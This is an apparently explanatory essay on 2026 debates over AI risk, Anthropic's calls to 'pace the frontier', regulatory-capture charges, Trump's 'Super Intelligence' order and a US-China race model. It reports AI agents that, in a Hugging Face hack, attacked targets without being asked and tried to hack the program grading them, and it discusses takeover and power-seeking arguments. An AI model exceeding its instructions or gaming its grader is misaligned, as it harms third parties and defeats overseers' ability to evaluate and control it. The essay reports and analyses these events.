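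Koopman (2026), in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, argues that Altman's Renaissance comparison risks a future of elite patronage, and that the world needs another Industrial Revolution, which would spread prosperity widely. The Industrial Revolution did eventually spread prosperity, but British workers' wages rose little in its first decades. People who expect AI to repeat it should therefore say how long they think the gains will take to spread.

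### A reason to invest and to hurry

A very large promise can justify spending even when success is unlikely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. An investor who gives the plan a one-in-ten chance of success needs a return of $8 trillion to break even. That sounds implausible for an ordinary software company but possible for one that might end most disease. Extinction warnings use the same arithmetic, since a small probability of a very large outcome still matters. Both arguments depend on the probability, so readers have reason to check where it came from.

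Some of the essays seem to be aimed at investors. Zuckerberg published his shortly before Meta's quarterly results, as TechSpot notes, and ended it by praising the company's ability to build "massive infrastructure". The Decoder described a post that Altman wrote in early 2025 as "a soothing pill for investors". Gary Marcus had already dismissed "The Intelligence Age" as a sales pitch, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

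The promise is also an argument for speed because, as Andreessen argued, delay leads to deaths. Amodei adds a political argument. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to help democracy, so he wants democratic countries to get ahead by "scaling quickly" and by keeping chips from their adversaries. When one country hurries, its rivals then have a reason to hurry too.

The leaders have answered this criticism. Amodei says that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people can change the risks, so he has mostly talked about the risks. But if the benefits will come regardless, they are no reason for Anthropic in particular to build the technology. Altman said in September 2026 that a slower pace would be "well worth this cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. When he called for limits in November, he wrote that this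 was not a natural position for him: "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more", in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Anthropic's prospectus shows how hard it is to combine promises about AI with restraint in developing it. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also reports that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. The company's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity", and the Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the document. But Anthropic also wrote, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Investors can sue over misleading statements in a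 prospectus, which they can't easily do over an essay about the future.

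## AI companies call for a slowdown, 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". In September he asked the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind said they agreed. Amodei says new evidence changed his mind, while some critics point to the money Anthropic was about to raise.

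### Neither doom nor complacency

The January essay covers the dangers that Amodei had mostly left out of "Machines of Loving Grace". He asks readers to imagine that his "country of geniuses", with a population of 50 million, appears somewhere in the world around 2027. A national security adviser would worry that the geniuses might be hostile, that terrorists might use them, or that a dictator or a company might seize power with their help. The adviser would also worry that even peaceful geniuses might put everyone else out of work, and that such rapid change might do unforeseen harm.

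Amodei rejects "doomerism", which he defines as both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thinks that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people got the most attention, demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and made a backlash certain. By 2026, in his view, many American policymakers had gone to the other extreme, and some denied that AI carried any risks.

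Amodei also rejects the argument that AI will inevitably try to take over. The usual version is that a system trained on many tasks learns that power helps with all of them, and so seeks it everywhere. Amodei objects that this is a vague argument about incentives rather than a proof, and that it assumes the AI has a single goal. According to him, Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text. He doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because some of those characters are bad, and a model that has read many stories about machines rebelling might come to expect that it will rebel too.

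This puts him between LeCun, who doubts that a machine would want to dominate anyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect extinction. One advantage of his view is that researchers can look for destructive characters in existing models. But it gives no firm reason to expect the good characters to prevail in much more capable models.

In January Amodei thought a slowdown would fail. If one company stopped, its rivals would build the same systems almost as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He allowed for a "slight moderation", in which democracies denied their adversaries chips for a few years and used the lead to build AI more carefully. He also wrote that much stronger action might become right if there were better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*,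 recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

By June, Amodei thought some of that evidence had arrived. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he considered a threat to banks and critical infrastructure. He had previously supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Now he wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Governments could block or withdraw any model that failed.

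Although he wanted governments to be stricter with AI, in the same essay he asked for faster approval of new medicines, including those AI discovers. Drugs typically spend seven to eight years with the American or European regulator, and he wanted the agencies to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments.

A weakness in the comparison with aircraft became obvious within weeks. A test before release can catch a dangerous product, but in July a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still developing its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem. Apollo's business is testing AI systems, and it has been preparing to offer the alternative it recommends, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is plainly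 right.

### Employees speak up

Employees of AI companies asked for a slower pace before Amodei did. They published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and he linked to it when he used the same phrase in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, and newspapers quickly turned his widely read warning into a question about odds. The Los Angeles Times, for example, asked in a headline whether there was really a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits Coxon with making safety concerns mainstream. He mentions the suspicion that the resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign, but considers it irrelevant.

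NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, meaning before he fully owned them. That makes it hard to explain his warning as a way of selling the company, which matters if the question is whether companies warn people for their own benefit. But giving up money only shows that he believed what he wrote. AI companies also don't hire at random, and Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of its work on safety. A worried employee there is therefore weaker evidence of danger than an equally worried employee at a company that attracts people who expect no trouble.

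### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One reason Amodei gave for his change of mind was that AI had been improving "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. But he had expected something like this in January, when he wrote that AI might be able to build the next generation by itself within one or two years. Recursive self-improvement therefore can't be the whole explanation, although its speed may have surprised him. There is some outside evidence of the acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

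Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face attack. He describes agents that attacked targets without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's own models had been involved in similar but less serious incidents, and he wants every company to behave as if the attack had happened to it.

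The argument needs both reasons. If AI were improving slowly, OpenAI would have years to correct whatever went wrong in July before its agents became much more dangerous, and fast progress would be less alarming if the agents had behaved well. The weakest part is the forecast of 6 to 12 months, which is a guess, but people will be able to check it by September 2027. The argument doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, so a reader who finds *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unconvincing can still want to prevent a botnet that shuts down hospitals.

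Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, to check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its promises. He compared them to the bank supervisors who work inside some large banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. He warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step, which it could take without anyone else's consent.

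Under pacing, companies would keep training models and making technical progress, which Amodei expects would "still seem fast", but they would take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that it is safe. He hopes to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for better day-to-day operations, alignment research, more testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

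Amodei opens the September essay with his father's death and his own early-stage cancer, which doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. This makes it hard to accuse him of indifference to patients waiting for a cure, as Andreessen accuses people who want to slow AI. In Entman's terms, Amodei defines the problem as capabilities outrunning safety, and part of the cause as a commercial "race to the bottom". The moral judgement is more awkward because Anthropic is one of the companies racing. Amodei deals with this by distinguishing the race to the bottom from a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds and others copy it.

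### Who agreed and who didn't

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, which people can check. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right," which doesn't commit xAI to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

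David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on technology, opposed the slowdown, and so did Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses. Critics who look for a financial motive among the supporters have reason to look for one among the opponents too, since Nvidia earns most of its money from the chips that AI companies buy to race each other.

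The media scholar Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objected to his role in ending it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation can change what companies find profitable. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He wants people to take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

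Amodei accepts part of this, since he wants laws and says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Karpf would give elected governments more power over companies, but Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, fears what governments would do with it. He objects that Amodei spends pages on how to align AI and none on how to align the officials who would hold a kill switch over it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

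Others thought the plan was too weak. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until federal rules exist. Sanders compared the industry to a driver speeding towards a cliff who needs to brake, not just slow down a little, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

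Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, answers that a stop would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wishes Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. A pause that China joined and other countries could verify would remove the first reason, so Amodei would have to rely on the other two. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for Amodei's belief that people can build powerful AI safely.

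### What the companies had done by December

On 15 October Anthropic admitted its first permanent evaluators, six METR employees who received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings without permission, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only certain information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may say publicly whether a removal was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, and names the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators. SecureBio does narrower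 reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

These are substantial rights, because an evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish can't warn the public if the company objects. But six people are very few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says the comparison with banking is unfavorable to Anthropic, since large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided fully employee-like access, because both have trade secrets to protect.

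Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. The company used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

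Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is less substantial beside METR's finding. If AI has doubled the speed of progress, a company that made no progress for six weeks would need only six more weeks to catch up to where it would have been at the old speed, and would then pull ahead. The actual delay held back progress less than this because other research continued.

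Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, but the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") notes that the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. The report adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing advanced models after promising to slow down. The two companies replied that they had planned to moderate the pace, not to stop. OpenAI did withhold one model in September. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

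After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using the model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction under control.

The comparison is a good one because a fixed wait has little effect when progress is slow and a large effect when it is fast. The table shows how many generations of AI a company could build in a year if each took the time shown and the company had to wait before using it to help build the next. For simplicity, the table leaves out any other work the company might do on the next model during the wait.

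| Time to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's own 14-day wait would hardly slow a company that needs six months to build each model. If AI cut the building time to a week, that wait would still allow 17 generations a year. Even the 90-day wait would allow almost four, about twice as many as the six-month company builds with no wait. These figures support Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who said that nothing in the proposal "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". Amodei could answer that 90 days gives people time to notice a dangerous model before it helps to build a worse one, while with no wait they might have a week.

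The wait is one of five principles that he wants Congress to put into law. The others are risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent tests with a government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. His position had changed a good deal in eleven months:

| 2026 | What Amodei asked for | What he ruled out |
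|---|---|---|
| January | Limited rules on disclosure, and controls on chip exports | Stopping AI or slowing it substantially |
| June | Compulsory outside tests, and a government power to block releases | Stricter controls, such as those on nuclear materials, for the time being |
| September | Slower growth in capabilities, evaluators inside companies, and agreements between companies and between countries | Halting training |
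| November | A law with five principles, including a 60- to 90-day wait | Stopping or pausing AI development |

This is less of a reversal than it looks, because he had said in the January essay that stronger evidence would justify stronger action. Still, in January he saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop, and by September he thought it was worth trying to negotiate with them. Altman had moved further by November, when he called for limits on superintelligence.

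### Are the warnings self-serving?

Critics had accused AI companies of self-serving warnings before the companies called for a slowdown. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his hope and fear about AI. He compared people to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when people turn on the light, they find real creatures, which are AI systems that nobody fully understands. Sacks replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

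In his reply, Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting to shape the rules and says the rules harm its smaller competitors. Other critics say that a frightening product attracts investors because it sounds powerful. Each of these three claims needs different evidence. A selfish motive, like that of Andreessen's bootleggers, wouldn't show whether the danger is real, but it would be a reason to rely less on the companies' word.

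#### Advertising

The charge that these warnings are advertising would be well supported if company leaders privately dismissed the dangers, or if the warnings had no downside for them and reliably came before they needed money. The available evidence is mostly about timing. Quartz called the January essay a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company publicly expressing worry. The Decoder notes that the June essay appeared in the same month that Anthropic filed a draft for its share sale. The September essay came during preparations for the sale, and the November essay came less than two weeks after trading began.

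The timing looks suspicious, but nearly everything a company publishes in the year it prepares to go public will fall close to some financial event. Amodei was also working on AI safety in 2016, long before he had an AI company to promote. Anthropic's shares rose about 5 per cent on the day he announced the delay, so investors evidently didn't see it as a disaster. They may even have liked hearing that its models could soon help to build their successors, but one day in a volatile first fortnight of trading isn't enough to tell.

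Amodei replies that public concern about AI is justified and that the industry's problems go beyond publicity. His best evidence is that Anthropic has made real sacrifices, such as the delay. But he also says that caution benefits a company, because recruits, and sometimes customers and the press, prefer one that behaves responsibly, which is how the race to the top is supposed to work. The delay can therefore be both a sincere precaution and good publicity. The charge that the warnings are advertising explains their tone better than their content, since a company that only wanted to sound powerful would not need to ask for a law that could block its products.

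#### Shaping the rules

A company could also warn about AI to gain a say in AI regulation and then ask for rules that barely restrain the company. A gap between what its leaders write and what its lobbyists support would be evidence of this.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI says there is a gap between what Anthropic calls for and the legislation it supports. He praised Amodei's November essay but said that Anthropic had supported exactly one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, this was a draft the industry wrote in October. It would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models to cases of imminent catastrophic harm. The essay asks for nearly the opposite. Bullock believes people at Anthropic now describe the bill as a mistake, an explanation he finds implausible.

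This is the strongest evidence for any version of the charge, because it concerns what the company did. Bullock goes too far when he adds that everything about Anthropic's past lobbying suggests it wants as little oversight as possible. Amodei says the company helped to pass laws in California and New York and supported another in Illinois. Those laws are mild, however, because they mainly require disclosure, which is easy for a company that already publishes long reports on its models. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with the California law and kept a separate one that it treats as its real policy.

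Amodei's answer is in the details of the November proposal, under which federal law would set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies that obey it could still be sued for the harm they cause. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. He also promises to make the law one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by having somebody write the strong bill that the essay describes and having Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. This had not happened by the end of November.

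A law that looks strong could also fail even if everyone acts in good faith. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so regulators who approve models one by one might give companies "a stamp of approval" for carrying on dangerously.

#### Shutting out rivals

Strict rules can help a large company if they hurt its competitors more. But the California and New York laws exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so Sacks's claim that such laws damage start-ups is weak when applied to these two. Lawfare also observes that Amodei repeatedly asks legislators to spare smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier.

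Le Pogam's subtler objection is that rules written for companies with large legal teams let those companies "close the club" behind them. A start-up is exempt only while it stays small. If complying with a future law cost $25 million a year, that would be 5 per cent of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, but only 0.05 per cent for one with $50 billion. The law would then burden the newest challengers most. Legislators could reduce the problem by raising the requirements gradually as a company grows.

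Anthropic's six-week delay counts against the version of the charge that concerns rivals at the frontier, because a company that delays its own model gives competitors a chance to catch up. An agreement that slowed everyone equally would be more suspicious, because it would tend to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in front. If keeping their lead were the main motive, the leaders should favour a slowdown and the companies behind them should oppose it. The replies in September fit this only partly. Altman was in favour and Gomez against, but Musk and Hassabis also supported Amodei, although Alberto doubts that the other companies can catch up with the leading two.

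Amodei openly wants to keep advanced chips from China and to stop its companies from copying American models. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei says he fears what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI. The measures would also protect Anthropic from foreign competition, so it's unclear from his support for them which reason matters more to him.

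## How governments and election campaigns use the narratives

Amodei's five principles need an act of Congress, so their adoption depends on politicians. Governments and candidates have used all three narratives since 2023. Yudkowsky, Verdon and Andreessen wrote mostly about humanity or civilisation, but politicians have usually tied the narratives to their own country's interests, because they have to please voters and worry about foreign rivals.

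### From Bletchley to a race for dominance

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. They welcomed AI's "enormous global opportunities" and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether people misused them or lost control of them. They didn't mention extinction. A government could accept the word "catastrophic" whether or not it agreed with Yudkowsky's warnings, because the word covers anything from a failed power grid to human extinction.

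Fifteen months later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He also argued that restrictions would unfairly help established companies, which is the accelerationists' charge of regulatory capture. The full speech is in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

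In January 2025, President Trump made "global AI dominance" official policy in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025). In July his administration published its *AI Action Plan*, whose summary says the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". The claim about standards is doubtful as a general rule, because the European Union's privacy law changed websites all over the world even though few of the largest internet companies are European.

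Entman's four questions show how much the official story changed in under two years:

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Vance in Paris, February 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. | Fear and regulation could cripple a promising industry. | Another country could get ahead. |
| What caused it? | Nobody fully understands what these models can do. | Governments are too cautious, above all in Europe. | Rivals are competing hard, and rules at home slow down building. |
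| Who deserves blame or praise? | Developers have a special responsibility, but the signatories blame nobody. | Builders deserve praise, and worriers achieve nothing. | American innovators deserve to win. |
| What should people do? | Cooperate across borders on research and testing. | Build, under light rules. | Speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead abroad. |

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit warned about AI itself, but by 2025 the US administration was warning about a foreign country. Its full AI Action Plan includes research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so the administration hadn't dropped the subject, but the summary that most people read leaves it out.

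Accelerationism and the promise of abundance also changed. The founders of e/acc wanted less central control for the sake of intelligence in general, and wouldn't have cared which country produced it. Vance and the Action Plan call for less regulation too, but they put a national government in charge of the race. Like Altman and Amodei, the administration promises human flourishing, but it promises this "Golden Age" to "the American people".

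### Washington and Beijing answer the call to slow down

Trump rejected calls for AI safety rules three times in three days after Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, according to Scribner (2026), *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. On the Sunday he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers and said that "whoever wins AI wins". On the Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. CBS News could not establish which powers he meant (*Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

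Trump explained this a little further at the United Nations on 22 September, when he said that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. Prosecutors can deter some recklessness, but they usually act after the damage, so relying on them assumes that people would survive a serious failure and could try again. A guardrail that depends on having a clever president also lasts only until that president's term ends.

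In the same speech he compared the warnings to the "hoax" of climate change and claimed that "the very same people" were behind both. Some people do hold both views. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had named runaway AI as an existential threat alongside the climate crisis, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026). But most of the engineers who signed the warnings about AI had no part in the climate debate, and the evidence for one danger has no bearing on the other.

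Vance accepted that AI has risks but thought it odd that so many companies were "begging the government to regulate them", which he said felt like "a Trojan horse".

Chinese officials and state media were suspicious of Amodei for a different reason. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reported that the state-backed newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" against China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that stoking fear and confrontation harms the global governance of AI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026) ("China sees the proposal to slow AI development as a 'Cold War tactic'").

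Trump opposed Amodei's slowdown plan because it would help China, since a slowdown by American companies alone would give Chinese companies a chance to catch up. The Global Times opposed it because it would hold China back, as Amodei had also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted in Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

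The Global Times warned that shutting China out would raise the "risks of loss of control", presumably because Chinese laboratories would have to repeat mistakes that others had already learned from. People who fear AI should take this argument seriously, but the newspaper didn't offer a Chinese slowdown in return for being let in.

Both governments then did more than these replies suggested. Axios reported that after Trump met President Xi Jinping in late September, the White House announced regular talks on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next exchange due by November. On 29 September, two weeks after writing that AI needed no guardrail except himself, Trump signed a White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's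 board. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce it in court.

### Why the White House says "Super Intelligence"

The administration changed its vocabulary within about ten days. In June 2026 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still used "artificial intelligence (AI)". In September Trump asked his followers on his social network, Truth Social, to vote on a new name, and in at least one poll they chose "superior intelligence". He announced "super intelligence" in his UN speech. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes him explaining that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake, and it is not fake". He also wondered aloud whether he had the power to make the name stick. RedState, which supports him, thinks the name probably won't stick.

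Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September (White House, 2026). The text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. In the order, Trump argues that today's systems "far exceed" what people imagined when they named the field seventy years ago, and that official terms should reflect "limitless opportunities". Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever the law allows, and must not acknowledge the old terms. They don't have to change earlier regulations or contracts.

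Journalists saw another motive in the timing. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that the new name follows protests over data centres, worry about jobs, and warnings from Trump's advisers that distrust of AI could lose Republicans votes. The Hindustan Times also describes the change as an attempt to improve AI's reputation. Trump may have wanted that and still believed that "artificial" is a poor word.

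The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition closer to the grand language at the start of the order.

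Campaigners who warn about superintelligence now have to explain which meaning they intend, because the government's new name for AI is a term researchers already used in a different sense. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would ban superintelligence in the researchers' sense, with penalties like those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Under the government's usage, a ban on superintelligence would also cover the chatbot on America.gov, a federal website that Trump launched on the day of the order to answer questions about public services.

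Walker couldn't establish whether Trump meant to take over the existing term "superintelligence". If he did, he also risked alarming readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose main reassurance is that nobody has built it. On the official website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government now writes that it intends to win a race for "Super Intelligence". It also reuses the Action Plan's sentence about ecosystems and global standards, with "SI" in place of "AI".

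Other countries haven't adopted the American wording. The White House calls its new talks with Beijing the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune.

### The race with China

Accelerationists and people who want to slow AI both appeal to the race with China. Accelerationists treat it as a reason to reject almost any delay. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable but thought it important to stay ahead.

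Amodei wants to keep the American lead too, but as something to spend on safety.

Trump's boasts about the American lead weaken his own argument, because the race is a strong reason to hurry only if the lead is small. He says the United States leads "by a lot", and RedState adds that it has at least 4,767 data centres to China's 376, though data centres vary so much in size that the count proves little. A country that was two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still come first.

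A simple model shows what else the slogan "whoever wins AI wins" takes for granted. Suppose a country scores 100 if it gets advanced AI first, 0 if it comes second, and 0 if AI kills everyone. The two countries are equally matched, so if both race or both slow down, each has an even chance of coming first. If both slow down there is no danger, but if either races, there is a chance *p* that everyone dies. These are the average scores for the United States:

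| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US slows down | 50 | 0 |
| The US races | 100 × (1 − p) | 50 × (1 − p) |

If *p* is 10 per cent and China slows down, the United States scores 90 by racing and 50 by slowing down. If China races, the United States scores 45 by racing and 0 by slowing down. The United States therefore races whatever China does. China reasons the same way, so both score 45 when they could have scored 50 by slowing down together. If *p* is 60 per cent, racing while China slows down scores only 40, so the United States would rather slow down too, provided it can be sure that China has. If China races, the United States still does better by racing.

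The two countries need a different kind of agreement in each case. At 60 per cent, each only has to see that the other has slowed down, so inspectors would be enough. At 10 per cent, each would gain by cheating, so the agreement also needs penalties.

A country will accept more danger if it believes that only the winner counts. The break-even risk in this table is 50 per cent because second place is worth nothing, as in Trump's slogan. Being the second country with railways was still worth something. If second place in AI were worth 40, two countries that slowed down would score 70 each on average, and racing against a rival that had slowed down would no longer be the better choice once the risk reached 30 per cent.

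Amodei's plan has a problem that also appears in the model. Chip controls may lengthen the American lead and so make it easier to slow down, but they also give Beijing a reason to doubt that Washington wants an agreement. The Global Times made this point within two days. The newspaper's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who think both American camps want to contain China and disagree only about how. That is unfair to those who fear extinction, since Americans would gain nothing from leading the race if AI killed them, but it fits what Johnson, Bessent and Amodei recommended rather well.

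### The super PACs

The three narratives also reached the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Supporters of light regulation launched one, Leading the Future, in August 2025. By the end of that year it had raised $125 million from donors including Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), it copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of collecting a very large fund, punishing a few opponents and rewarding friends in both parties. Its affiliate Think Big supports Democrats, and its affiliate American Mission supports Republicans.

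Leading the Future's main opponent was Public First, which wants stricter rules. Public First Action, part of the same network as Public First, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June to oppose Leading the Future.

The two networks disagree most sharply about state laws. Leading the Future wants a single set of federal rules to replace them, and its opponents want states to keep the right to make their own. This is why Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written his state's AI law. He was running in a Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan.

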